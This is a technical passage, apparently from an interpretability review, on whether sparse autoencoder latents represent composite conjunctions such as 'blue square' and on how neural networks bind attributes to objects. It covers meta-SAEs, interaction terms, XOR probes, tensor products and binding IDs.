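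A meta-SAE trained on completely random directions should explain around a tenth of the variance, far below 55%, so the simplest version of the objection fails. Copying 2,304 of the 49,152 directions would explain only about 5% of the variance. Random directions in 768 dimensions also overlap slightly by chance, so the best four of 2,304 random meta-latents would explain roughly another 5%.

But decoder directions could be far from random without being composite. If most of them lay within 100 of the 768 dimensions, randomly chosen meta-latents in those dimensions could explain about a third of the variance. If the network gave "cat" and "dog" similar directions, even an ideal dictionary would have to reproduce that similarity, and a meta-SAE could use it to explain variance. Leask and colleagues did not report a comparison with random directions that had the same overall spread as the real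 ones. Such a comparison would have distinguished the first possibility from finer structure.

The match with the 3,072-latent SAE suggests that the meta-latents aren't just accidental patterns among decoder directions, since such patterns would be unlikely to resemble directions that another SAE uses to reconstruct GPT-2's activations. But the match doesn't show that these directions are parts of composite latents. A narrow SAE may learn one latent for a whole family of related features, and the meta-SAE could find the same average direction from the family's individual latents.

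A better control compares two dictionaries of the same width. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs whose first few thousand latents had to reconstruct the activations by themselves, and so did several larger groups that included them. This discourages later latents from replacing general ones. They then trained meta-SAEs on the decoder directions of these dictionaries and of ordinary BatchTopK ones, with a quarter as many meta-latents as latents and about four active at a time. At 36,864 latents, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. The ordinary figure rose with dictionary width, while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly constant.

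Decomposability therefore depends on how the SAE was trained, and some of it must come from the training objective rather than the network. The increase with width is also what we would expect if wider dictionaries contained more composites. But the 13-point gap may not come only from composition, because absorption also puts shared components into decoder directions. In the main experiments of Bussmann and colleagues, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. We also can't tell whether the remaining 42% reflects composites that survived or similarities between the network's own features. Some of these researchers also worked on the original meta-SAE study, so the result is only partly independent of it.

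### What co-occurrence can show

Levinson provides a more independent test, using an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large and a meta-SAE with 1,800. Levinson's main aim was to train the two together so that the SAE would learn less decomposable directions, but he also measured how often latents fire together. He used the phi coefficient $\varphi$, the correlation between two on-off variables, which is zero if two latents fire together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less often. He averaged $|\varphi|$ over about 209 million pairs of latents and treated a lower average as a sign of more atomic latents.

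The coloured shapes show why this inference is risky. Suppose all nine objects are equally common. In the factored dictionary, the latents for blue and square are active together as often as they would be by chance, so $\varphi = 0$. But the latents for blue and red are never active together, so $\varphi = -1/2$. In the composite dictionary, every pair of latents has $\varphi = -1/8$.

| Dictionary | Pairs of latents | Values of $\lvert\varphi\rvert$ | Mean $\lvert\varphi\rvert$ |
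|---|---|---|---|
| factored | 15 | 0.5 for 6 pairs, 0 for 9 | 0.2 |
| composite | 36 | 0.125 for all | 0.125 |

The composite dictionary has a lower average correlation between latents, although its latents are less atomic. Merging two correlated features removes their correlation from the dictionary, so an SAE that merges many features can appear to have more independent latents. Co-occurrence is more informative for a particular pair. If latents for "blue" and "square" regularly fire together, the dictionary at least sometimes represents the two features separately.

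The measured effect was also small. The jointly trained SAE had a mean $\lvert\varphi\rvert$ of about 0.0021, 7.5% below its ordinary counterpart's 0.00227. But four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215, only about 2% above the jointly trained one.

In Levinson's examples, the ordinary SAE had a single latent for the word "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too", and another for "let", covering "let's go", "let me now turn to" and giving permission. The jointly trained SAE had separate latents for these uses. A word normally has only one of its meanings at a time, so each original latent represented one use or another, not a conjunction of them. Showing that a decoder direction decomposes therefore doesn't establish whether the latent represents a conjunction or a set of alternatives.

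### Parts that survive in wider dictionaries

Peng and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that latents for separate parts don't disappear as dictionaries grow, as they should if composite latents were replacing them. They predicted that wider SAEs would keep the most common features of narrower ones and add rarer ones, and tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, one from Google and one from Nvidia. About 70% of the directions in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in every wider SAE, up to 131,072 latents.

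Their default threshold was also a cosine of 0.7, just below the 0.707 between "blue square" and "blue". With nine composites, one could match each of the six original parts to a different composite and wrongly conclude that every part had survived. But Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation of their activations, again with a threshold of 0.7. The activations of "blue" and "blue square" have a correlation of only 0.5 when all nine objects are equally common, so this match would have failed the test. By this measure, 60% of the latents persisted for the Google model and 66% for Nvidia's.

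Between 26% and 59% of directions also matched across dictionaries trained on different data, at the same cosine threshold. A stricter rule accepted a match only when neither latent had another candidate match, which would exclude a "blue" latent that resembled three composites. This lowered the range only to between 25% and 57%. For comparison, principal component analysis produced at most 15% matches and usually close to none.

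These results show that many latents in narrow SAEs are stable, which is evidence against every latent being an arbitrary product of its dictionary's width. They are much weaker evidence about what wide SAEs add. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of the latents in the widest dictionary. The other 98% could include both rare features and composites, since a dictionary can keep "blue" and "square" while adding "blue square". Peng and colleagues can't easily determine whether the added latents are composites by decomposing them, because they use the 131,072 latents of their widest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms.

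Peng and colleagues found mixtures at intermediate widths. In the 512-latent SAE for the Google model, a general latent for "a" detected 88% to 100% of the examples for each of four two-letter prefixes beginning with "a". In the 2,048-latent SAE, the corresponding latent detected only 24% of the examples beginning with "ab". Another latent, whose direction combined 0.85 of "ab" with 0.36 of "a", detected 87% of them. The general latent recovered at larger widths. They call this mesoscale splitting because the general latent is missing only at intermediate widths.

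The recovery may have less to do with width than with the number of active latents. Their SAEs used 32 active latents at small widths and 128 at the two largest. When they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared. This agrees with the toy result that too low an L0 causes mixing, and it may partly explain the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAE with 98,304 latents had an average L0 of only 44. The two studies also used different activations. An embedding summarises a whole text, while a GPT-2 activation belongs to a single position, and this could affect which features occur together.

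### Concepts spread over several latents

In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on several layers of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the latents with HowNet, a database in which experts describe concepts using basic units of meaning called sememes. For each sememe, they looked for the single latent that best identified the associated entities, then for the best combination of latents across layers. Only about 1% of sememes corresponded to a single latent, and most needed more than six.

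Hu and colleagues concluded that latents are usually finer-grained than human concepts, and that concepts are compositions of latents. A composite dictionary would give the same result, even though each composite latent covers several concepts. If the dictionary has no latent for "blue", one has to combine "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" to find all the blue objects. In HowNet, combining latents helped mainly by finding more of the relevant entities. Composite latents predict this, but so does ordinary splitting, in which each latent covers a narrower kind of thing.

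Their definition of an atom doesn't exclude composites either. It requires latents to reconstruct the activations with few active at a time and to remain distinguishable from one another. If at most $K$ latents are active, the largest similarity between any two must be below

$$\frac{1}{2K - 1}$$

A factored dictionary of coloured shapes uses two latents per object, so the limit is 1/3, and its perpendicular directions satisfy it. A composite dictionary uses one latent per object, so the limit is 1, and its directions also satisfy it, as any set of distinct directions would.

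Hu and colleagues also found that SAEs that more fully met this condition had latents with more consistent meanings, including SAEs trained on the image generators Stable Diffusion v1.5 and FLUX.2-klein-9B. But a latent for blue squares also has a consistent meaning, so consistency isn't evidence against composite latents. A more direct test would be to give an image model coloured shapes in controlled combinations and leave some combinations out of the SAE's training data. A latent for "blue" should still fire on a blue shape the SAE wasn't trained on, whereas a dictionary of composites would have no latent for that combination.

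## How can one tell whether the model itself represents the conjunction?

A "blue square" latent can come from a network that represents "blue" and "square" separately, or from one that represents blue squares as such. To tell these cases apart, take the average activation vector $x_{ij}$ for objects of colour $i$ and shape $j$, and write it as

$$x_{ij} = c_i + s_j + g_{ij}$$

Here $c_i$ depends only on the colour, $s_j$ depends only on the shape, and the interaction term $g_{ij}$ is the remainder. If every interaction term is zero, the activations contain nothing about blue squares beyond their colour and shape, so the composite latent is an artifact of the dictionary. If the term for blue squares is large and later layers use it, the network itself represents the conjunction. A network can also have an interaction term that it never uses.

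The split becomes unique if we require the interaction terms to average to zero for every colour and every shape. Then

$$g_{ij} = x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{i\cdot} - \bar{x}_{\cdot j} + \bar{x}$$

where the three averages are over objects of colour $i$, objects of shape $j$, and all nine objects.

### Five dimensions or nine

Without interactions, each of the nine averages is the sum of one of three colour vectors and one of three shape vectors. The averages then span at most five dimensions rather than six, because adding the same vector to every colour vector and subtracting it from every shape vector leaves them unchanged. Nine linearly independent vectors would span nine dimensions. With ten colours and ten shapes, the averages span at most 19 dimensions without interactions, compared with 100 if they are linearly independent.

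The vectors also form parallelograms:

$$x_{\text{blue square}} - x_{\text{blue circle}} = x_{\text{red square}} - x_{\text{red circle}}$$

Both sides equal the difference between "square" and "circle", so the cosine between them is 1. In a local code, where the nine objects have perpendicular directions, the cosine is 0.

Both checks also work on the decoder directions of composite latents, but these are usually scaled to length one, which can break the parallelograms if some colours or shapes are stronger than others. The scaling doesn't change the number of dimensions the directions span, but counting dimensions can miss an interaction. If the network exaggerated the difference between squares and circles for blue objects only, the nine vectors would still span five dimensions, although opposite sides of the parallelogram would no longer be equal. It is safer to multiply each decoder direction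 by its latent's average activation before doing both checks.

### How additive are real networks?

Real activations won't satisfy these relations exactly, so researchers measure how closely they hold. A common score is $R^2$, the share of the variation among the $x_{ij}$ that colour and shape averages account for. It is 1 when there are no interactions, but a local code also scores above 0. With three colours and three shapes, nine perpendicular directions score 0.5, because averaging over the red objects produces a "red" vector even if the network has no red feature. With $v$ colours and $v$ shapes, a local code scores $2/(v+1)$, which is about 0.18 when $v = 10$. A high score on a small grid is therefore weak evidence that the network represents colour and shape separately.

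Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, computed this kind of score for several families of image models, including CLIP and DINO. The scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so the activations were partly additive. One of the datasets varies six attributes at once, and both pairwise interactions and interactions among three or more attributes lower the score.

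The method may also miss some conjunctions. Before computing $R^2$, Uselis and colleagues kept only the part of the activations that linear probes for the individual concepts could read. If a network represented blue squares along a direction perpendicular to all of those probes, this step would remove that direction.

A harder test is to predict a combination that was left out of the fit. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (2025) describes a procedure that leaves out one item, fits a vector for each attribute to the remaining items, and compares the sum of the missing item's attribute vectors with its actual embedding. In a local code, the prediction for a blue square would have no component along the correct direction, so the code would fail this test even though it gets partial credit under $R^2$.

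One can also test whether the parts generalise by training a probe for "blue" on some colour-shape pairs and trying it on the others. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) points out that a probe that can decode a property from familiar pairs may still fail on new ones. If the activations are perfectly additive, however, probes need only two combinations per value. With ten colours and ten shapes, they could learn from 20 pairs and classify the other 80.

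Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations in each of three datasets and tested them on held-out combinations. Models with higher $R^2$ did better. Uselis and colleagues also prove a theorem for concepts with two values each. If probes trained on any permitted subset of combinations classify all the others correctly, and assign the same probabilities whichever subset they were trained on, then the activations must be additive and the directions of different concepts must be perpendicular. Requiring identical probabilities is a strong condition, which they call an idealisation. Without it, a probe can generalise despite interactions, as long as the interactions don't push any object across the probe's threshold.

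A probe's success on held-out pairs is good evidence that the network represents the parts, but a network can represent "blue" and "square" separately and also represent "blue square". The held-out pairs are new only to the probe, and the network may have been trained on many blue squares and learned something specific about them.

### Does the network use the interaction?

Once we have measured an interaction term, we can test its effect while holding the parts fixed. We run the network on a blue square up to the chosen layer, subtract $g_{\text{blue square}}$ from the activations there, and run the remaining layers. The colour and shape vectors are unchanged, so any change in behaviour comes from removing the interaction. As a control, we can subtract a random vector of the same length, since any large enough disturbance might change the output. If the network uses the conjunction, it should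 lose some response specific to blue squares but still identify the colour and the shape.

A network can represent a conjunction in one layer but not in the layer before it. For example, a later neuron can compute $\text{ReLU}(\text{blue} + \text{square} - 1)$ from activations that contain no interaction between blue and square, and its output will then contain one. So observing that the network's output depends on the combination isn't enough to show that a given layer represents the conjunction.

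A negative result can also mislead. The network may hold the same information at another position in the text, or later layers may compensate for the loss. The experiment may also use a task on which blue squares need no special treatment.

Positive results can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that copying part of an activation from one input to another can have the intended effect by switching on a normally dormant pathway. For example, suppose blue squares differ from other objects by an amount $\delta$ along a direction $u$, which no later layer reads. Later layers do read a perpendicular direction $r$, but the activation's component along $r$ is the same on every input. If we copy the component along $(u + r)/\sqrt{2}$ from a blue square into another object's activation, we add $\delta/2$ along $u$ and $\delta/2$ along $r$. The output changes because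 of the shift along $r$, which the network never used to recognise blue squares.

Subtracting the measured $g$ avoids this particular problem, because anything constant across inputs cancels when we compute $g$. A decoder direction, or a direction that researchers found by optimising for an effect, can still contain such a constant component.

The weights provide another test. If a neuron in the next layer has input weights $w$, the interaction term contributes $w \cdot g_{ij}$ to its input. We can isolate this contribution with the four objects from Olah's example of a neuron that selects black circles and white triangles:

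$$w \cdot (x_{\text{black circle}} + x_{\text{white triangle}} - x_{\text{black triangle}} - x_{\text{white circle}})$$

The colour and shape terms cancel in this expression, leaving only the interactions. If a neuron's input is higher for both wanted objects than for either unwanted one, the expression is positive, so its input must depend on interactions.

In a large network, few weight vectors will be exactly perpendicular to $g$, so one should compare the result with those for random vectors of the same length. Even a large value doesn't show that the neuron affects the output, and many small contributions may matter together. The weight test is therefore a good way to find candidates for the causal test, but can't replace that test.

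### Conjunctions that networks use

Arithmetic is a clear case where interactions are useful to a network. Suppose a neuron should fire when the last digit of a sum is 5, and its inputs represent the last digits of the two numbers separately. It should fire for 6 + 9 and 0 + 5, but not for 6 + 5 or 0 + 9. No weighted sum of these inputs with a threshold can do this, for the same reason as in the example of the black circles and white triangles.

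In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of latents estimates the approximate size of the sum. Another group works like a lookup table for single digits. One latent in this second group fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two groups produce 95.

The 6-and-9 latent also fires on text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, apparently because the network adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the network uses some conjunction of the two digits, regardless of the surrounding text.

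The latents for pairs of digits are weaker evidence that the network has a separate unit for each pair, because they come from a cross-layer transcoder. This is a sparse dictionary that imitates the network's neurons, and its training also favors using few latents at a time. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three other language models use a different method. They represent numbers along a helix and combine the helices of two numbers to get the helix of their sum.

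To see how this differs from a table, consider digits arranged on a circle. If $a$ and $b$ are their angles, the position of the sum has the coordinates

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b, \qquad \sin(a+b) = \sin a \cos b + \cos a \sin b$$

The products are interaction terms, so the additive test would correctly report a conjunction. But over all 100 pairs of digits, these terms span only two dimensions, whereas the interactions in a table with an unrelated entry for each pair could span 81. A sparse dictionary might divide the circle into many latents and make the circle look like a table. The number of dimensions the interactions span is therefore worth checking, as well as their size.

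Names are another likely case. To predict words about coffee after "Starbucks", a network needs more than the sum of the usual meanings of "star" and "bucks". PolySAE, a dictionary with explicit interactions between latents, uses the same example. Likewise, to predict that Michael Jordan played basketball, a network needs more than the general associations of "Michael" and "Jordan". Interaction terms might also help with scenes that contain several objects, because a sum of colours and shapes doesn't record which colour belongs to which shape.

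### ANDs and XORs as by-products

A linear probe can detect a conjunction even without an interaction term. If "blue" and "square" each add 1 to the probe's total, a threshold of 1.5 picks out the blue squares. So a successful probe for "blue square" doesn't show that the network represents the conjunction.

The exclusive or (XOR) is a stricter test. It is true when exactly one of two properties is present. For "blue" and "square", the probe's threshold would have to separate blue circles and red squares from blue squares and red circles, which is possible only with an interaction term.

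Samuel Marks expected such probes to fail on arbitrary pairs of properties, but in 2024 found that they succeeded. One experiment used statements about the locations of cities, each attributed to either Alice or Bob, and some containing the word "not". A probe on the activations of Meta's language model Llama 2 13B predicted almost perfectly whether exactly one of "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'" was true. The network has no obvious use for this information.

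*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. It studies networks that must make the AND of every pair of $m$ on-off features available to a linear readout, when only a few features are active at once. The obvious design uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

Their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and sets its threshold so that it fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both "blue" and "square" gives an estimate of "blue and square". Other active features will set off some of these neurons by accident, but rarely many at once, so the average is close to correct. Even if the input features are in superposition, the number of neurons has to grow only as $\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithmic factors. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation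 in Superposition* (2024) gives a similar result for a chosen list of pairs, where the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the list's length.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer makes all these ANDs readable with random weights and no training. For any two features, about half of the neurons give them weights of the same sign, and the rest give them weights of opposite signs. When both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, so after the ReLU those neurons are more active on average than the rest. When only one feature is active, the two groups have the same average. The difference between the two averages therefore gives a signal for the AND.

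The researcher supplies the readout in this argument, and later layers need not have one like it. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which takes up the same problem, treats its readout as a stand-in for either a linear probe or later layers that need many of the ANDs. In a language model, we want to know whether later layers use the ANDs or only a probe reads them. Hänni and colleagues warn that a direction can explain 80% of the variance without the network using it, and they extend the warning to SAE latents. A "blue square" latent might correctly reconstruct an interaction in the activations that has no role in the computation.

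But random weights alone probably don't explain the XORs in Llama. When Marks repeated the experiment after shuffling the weights within each parameter, the probe no longer beat 75% accuracy. A probe for "Alice or 'not'" achieves that accuracy without any interaction, so something about the trained network must matter. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes one wide layer with sparse inputs.

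One reader suggested that the network computes different features with some of the same attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. A head that carries information about both the speaker and the negation may write each a little differently when the other is present. Any consistent difference of this kind is an interaction term, even if it is only a side effect. The small size of the effect fits this account. The speaker and the negation were visible among the first three principal components of the activations, while their XOR started to appear only around the sixth.

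### Can activations settle the question?

Two essays draw broader conclusions from this problem. *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) separates two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak version, for which Smith sees considerable evidence, is that networks represent some properties as directions. The strong version, which Smith doubts, is that everything a network does consists of operations on such directions. Smith later wrote that "is wrong" would have been better in the title than "could be wrong".

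Smith argues that an SAE with room to spare could memorise combinations, as in the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes. A larger dictionary might then not bring us closer to a complete list of a network's parts, as the strong version implies it would. Smith compares such a dictionary to the naming scheme of a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story, who gives every number its own name and so misses the point of having a number system.

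Smith argues that one has to look at what the network does with a latent to find out what it means. In small Pythia language models, Smith found latents that seemed to indicate whether a noun was singular or plural, although their strongest examples suggested something more specific. Judged by those examples alone, the latents would look more like conjunctions than their function warrants.

Smith also argues that a network may have knowledge that no direction represents. The chess program AlphaZero can rank one move above another because of a long search through possible continuations, even though no component contains the reason. Similarly, several circuits could together process blue squares in a special way without producing an interaction term at any one layer. None of the tests on $g$ would detect this.

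*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (January 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses coloured shapes to argue that an SAE finds features of the activations, which are not guaranteed to match features of the model. Features of the activations describe the data at one layer compactly, while features of the model make the network's whole computation as simple as possible to describe.

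A reader replied that the activations alone should show that the coloured shapes factor into colours and shapes. The researchers agreed, but answered that the network may not use that structure. For example, suppose the activations are exactly additive, and the next layer has nine neurons, each with a threshold that only one colour-shape pair can reach. The rest of the network then works with pairs. If the next layer instead had six neurons for the separate colours and shapes, the activations before it could be identical. In either case, the additive test would correctly find no conjunction in those activations, but it couldn't show which description makes the rest of the network easier to understand.

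Greater sparsity also doesn't establish whether the model itself represents the conjunction, as the researchers pointed out in the comments. If an input contains three items from each of two groups and a composite dictionary has to represent every pairing, it needs nine active latents, while a factored one needs six. SAE training would then favor the factored dictionary, but the network might still use the pairs.

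Other readers thought interventions could resolve most of these cases. If steering with a latent or removing it has the expected effect, the network presumably uses it. The researchers accepted this as some evidence, but asked how to distinguish the network's own feature from a direction that is only close to it. For conjunctions, subtracting only the interaction term partly addresses this because it leaves the component features alone, but it requires knowing which components to hold fixed.

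Another reader considered the choice between "red square" and "red" plus "square" unimportant, because the combined effects of all the latents for red objects reveal the effect of red. This works if the effects are additive and the set of combinations is complete. The researchers replied that the same argument would apply to individual neurons, which also contain all the information when combined correctly, and that finding the right combinations is the whole purpose of a decomposition.

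They conceded that their argument wasn't conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be". They claim that a good decomposition probably needs information about how the network computes, such as activations from several layers, or gradients, which measure how sensitive later results are to each activation. Adding layers isn't enough by itself. If colour and shape can be factored in every layer, training a dictionary on several layers still rewards combining them, and the researchers agreed that standard transcoders have the same problem.

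A more radical option is to decompose the network's weights instead of looking for directions in its activations. One would divide the parameters into components and look for the division that gives the simplest account of the network's computation. A conjunction that the network uses might then appear as a component that matters for blue squares but not for other blue or square objects. Apollo Research was already working on this when the essay appeared. One of the researchers said that a sparsity penalty they had tried in that project, based on estimates of each component's effect on the output, was brittle and painful to train.

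## How do networks record which attribute belongs to which object?

A sum of features describes one object well enough, but it can't describe two. If an activation vector simply adds up the features in a scene with a red square and a blue circle, the result is

$$a_{\text{red}} + a_{\text{square}} + a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{circle}}$$

If a network represents a scene by adding up the vectors for its features, a blue square and a red circle give the same vector as a red square and a blue circle. The vector records which colours and shapes are present, but not which colour goes with which shape. This is the binding problem, which psychologists studied in human vision long before it came up in language models. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* gives another example, in which a duck on a capybara has the same sum as a capybara on a duck.

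### A test with two objects

Composite latents give "blue square" and "red square" separate entries in the dictionary, but this doesn't solve the problem if the direction of each composite latent is just the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. "Red square" and "blue circle" then add up to the same vector as "blue square" and "red circle", so the encoder receives the same input for both scenes and has to produce the same output. If all the features are perpendicular and have strength 1, the vector's projection onto each of the four composite directions is $\sqrt{2}$, so the projections can't identify the correct pair.

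Unequal strengths could break the tie. If "blue" and "square" have strength 2 and "red" and "circle" have strength 1, the projection onto "blue square" is 2.83, while the projection onto "red square" is 2.12. This only helps if each object's features share a strength that differs from the other object's.

Interaction terms also break the tie. If a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, the two scenes differ by

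$$g_{\text{blue square}} + g_{\text{red circle}} - g_{\text{red square}} - g_{\text{blue circle}}$$

This is also how far the four objects are from forming a parallelogram. If it is zero, a "blue square" latent can mean only that something is blue and something is square.

A simple test is therefore to show the network both scenes and see whether the latent fires only on the one that contains a blue square. If it fires equally on both, it doesn't detect blue squares, even if it seems to when shown single objects. Passing is weaker evidence that it does, because networks can distinguish pairs without having a feature for each one. The test also needs a vector that contains information about both objects, but a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has a separate vector for each token.

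Dual encoders, of which CLIP is the best known, compress a whole image into one vector and a whole caption into another, and are trained to match the two. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (2026) concludes that these vectors have ample capacity to represent binding but that the training objective barely rewards it, presumably because few training batches contain both a caption and the same caption with its attributes swapped. Other factors, such as regularisation or stopping training early, can then determine whether a model learns binding, and some models do worse than chance at telling the two captions apart.

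### Tensor products

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed binding two vectors by multiplying them. In the version that *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* describes, the product of a colour and a shape is a matrix containing every entry of one vector times every entry of the other. The first scene becomes

$$R = a_{\text{red}}\,a_{\text{square}}^\top + a_{\text{blue}}\,a_{\text{circle}}^\top$$

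To find the colour of the square, a later layer multiplies this matrix by the direction for "square":

$$R\,a_{\text{square}} = a_{\text{red}}\,(a_{\text{square}}^\top a_{\text{square}}) + a_{\text{blue}}\,(a_{\text{circle}}^\top a_{\text{square}}) = a_{\text{red}}$$

The last step assumes that the shape directions are perpendicular and have length one. If they overlap slightly, some blue leaks into the answer, and so does some of each additional object's color.

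A layer that always looks up the colour of the square can use fixed weights. If a question elsewhere in the input specifies the shape, the layer has to multiply two activations. Attention can do that, but a weighted sum followed by a ReLU can't do it exactly.

The main drawback is size, since the product of two vectors of 768 numbers has 589,824 numbers. Later variants compress the product back to the original length, but what is read back is then only approximate. *PolySAE* (2026) applies the same idea to sparse dictionaries. With tens of thousands of latents, a full set of products would be too large, so it uses a compressed form to model interactions between them.

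In a tensor product, every pair has an interaction term. If $c_i$ and $s_j$ are the colour and shape vectors, and $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{s}$ their averages, then

$$g_{ij} = (c_i - \bar{c})(s_j - \bar{s})^\top$$

If the colour vectors are perpendicular to each other and so are the shape vectors, the nine colour-shape products are also perpendicular. They then have the same geometry as a local code with nine unrelated units, so neither counting dimensions nor checking for parallelograms can distinguish the two. They differ on new combinations, because a network that multiplies its features has a vector for a green triangle before it is shown one, whereas a lookup table needs a new entry.

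An SAE could reasonably learn one latent per pair in either case. With $m$ features there are up to $m^2$ ordered pairs, so the dictionary would be enormous, but its "blue square" latent would match something in the network. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* cites a largely negative result on whether CLIP uses tensor products and some positive signs that trained recurrent networks do. Recurrent networks are an older architecture that reads its input one step at a time.

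### Matrix binding

A cheaper method keeps the vector at its original length. It represents an ordered pair of vectors $x$ and $y$ as

$$r = Ax + By$$

where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, such as two random rotations. If $x$ holds the features of the first object and $y$ those of the second, the first scene is

$$r = A(a_{\text{red}} + a_{\text{square}}) + B(a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{circle}})$$

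Swapping the colours changes $r$, because $Aa_{\text{red}}$ and $Ba_{\text{red}}$ are different directions. This works only if the matrices mark objects. If $A$ marked colours and $B$ marked shapes, the vector would be $A(a_{\text{red}} + a_{\text{blue}}) + B(a_{\text{square}} + a_{\text{circle}})$, which again doesn't record which colour goes with which shape.

A later layer can check whether the first object is red by projecting $r$ onto $Aa_{\text{red}}$. Finding out whether the scene contains a blue square is harder, since the blue square could be either object. Consider these four scenes:

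| First object | Second object | Contains a blue square? |
|---|---|---|
| blue square | red circle | yes |
| red circle | blue square | yes |
| blue circle | red square | no |
| red square | blue circle | no |

The vectors for the first two scenes add up to the same total as the vectors for the last two. No weighted sum with a threshold can therefore accept the first two and reject the others, for the same reason as in Olah's example of black circles and white triangles. The later layer needs a nonlinear step for each object, for example

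$$\text{ReLU}\big(r\cdot Aa_{\text{blue}} + r\cdot Aa_{\text{square}} - 1\big) + \text{ReLU}\big(r\cdot Ba_{\text{blue}} + r\cdot Ba_{\text{square}} - 1\big)$$

So $r$ contains all the information about binding, but has no direction for "blue square". That direction could first appear in the later layer's output. An SAE trained on $r$ would probably find duplicate latents for "blue", one for each matrix.

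Matrix binding gets noisier as objects are added, because all their features share the same space. If the directions are effectively random in $n$ dimensions, reading one of $f$ active features of strength 1 picks up noise of about $\sqrt{(f-1)/n}$. In 768 dimensions, with two features per object, the noise is about 0.06 for two objects and 0.23 for twenty. Attention layers do something similar to matrix binding, since each head passes information from other tokens through its own matrix, although these matrices need not resemble random rotations.

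### Separate tokens

A transformer can also store the two objects in separate vectors. In "a red square and a blue circle", attention can copy "red" to the token "square" and "blue" to the token "circle". The first token then holds $a_{\text{red}} + a_{\text{square}}$ and the second holds $a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{circle}}$. These sums have no interaction terms, and the pairing is preserved because they are at different tokens.

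To read the pair back, the network uses attention from a later token to find the token that matches "square", then copies the colour stored there. At the matching token, a threshold on the sum of "red" and "square" would be enough to detect a red square. So a composite latent could detect red squares accurately in text with many objects, even though the network had only added two features together.

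A token can also store a pointer to another token instead of copying that token's content. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* writes this as $t_i + A\,p_j$, where $t_i$ is the vector at one token and $p_j$ represents the position of the other. A later layer must read the position and then attend to it.

### Binding IDs

A third option is to mark both members of a pair with the same tag. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence for such tags, which they call binding IDs, using short texts that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that the activations at the name and at the country are

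$$f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where $e$ is the person, $a$ is the country, and $k$ is the number of the pair. When a question mentions Bob, the network looks up Bob's tag, finds the country with the matching tag, and answers "Bangkok".

The tags work only because the name and the country are at separate tokens. If we added everything into one vector, each tag would still appear in the total, but nothing would connect it to a particular person or country.

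Feng and Steinhardt tested the proposal on LLaMA 30B. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging activations over 500 samples, then used that difference to swap the tags without changing the names or countries. The table shows accuracy measured against the original text, corrected for any general preference for one answer.

| Tags exchanged | Question about first person | Question about second person |
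|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| on the people | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| on both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher. This is strong evidence for additive tags, especially because two exchanges that each ruin the answers cancel out when combined.

The tags encode more than token positions. When the researchers altered the position information so that the two people traded places, the answers hardly changed. The tags also transfer between topics. Tags estimated from sentences about coloured shapes, such as "The square is red," gave an accuracy of 0.71 when transplanted into texts about three people and their countries, compared with 0.88 for tags from the country task itself and about a third for random ones. Because the tags work for both countries and shapes, they can't be features for specific combinations such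 as "blue square."

When Feng and Steinhardt moved two binding IDs close together, the model could no longer distinguish the pairs, so a long list needs many well-separated IDs. In a multiple-choice task, they also found that another model, Tulu 13B, stored each option's letter directly at the option's text. That looks more like the separate-token method, and it doesn't require an interaction term either.

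*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* also raises the concern that an SAE might find no useful pattern in the tags if they were effectively random in each text. In these short lists, at least, the tags were consistent enough that averaging over many texts worked.

### Order, names and pointers

The early experiments used two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 and found that language models retrieve an item in three ways. The positional mechanism selects a group by its place in the order, such as second. This is compatible with the finding that tags aren't token positions, since a tag can record the order in which pairs were introduced. The lexical mechanism selects the group containing the name in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself.

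To separate the three, they ran a model on two texts, each of which lists what four people love and then asks about one of them:
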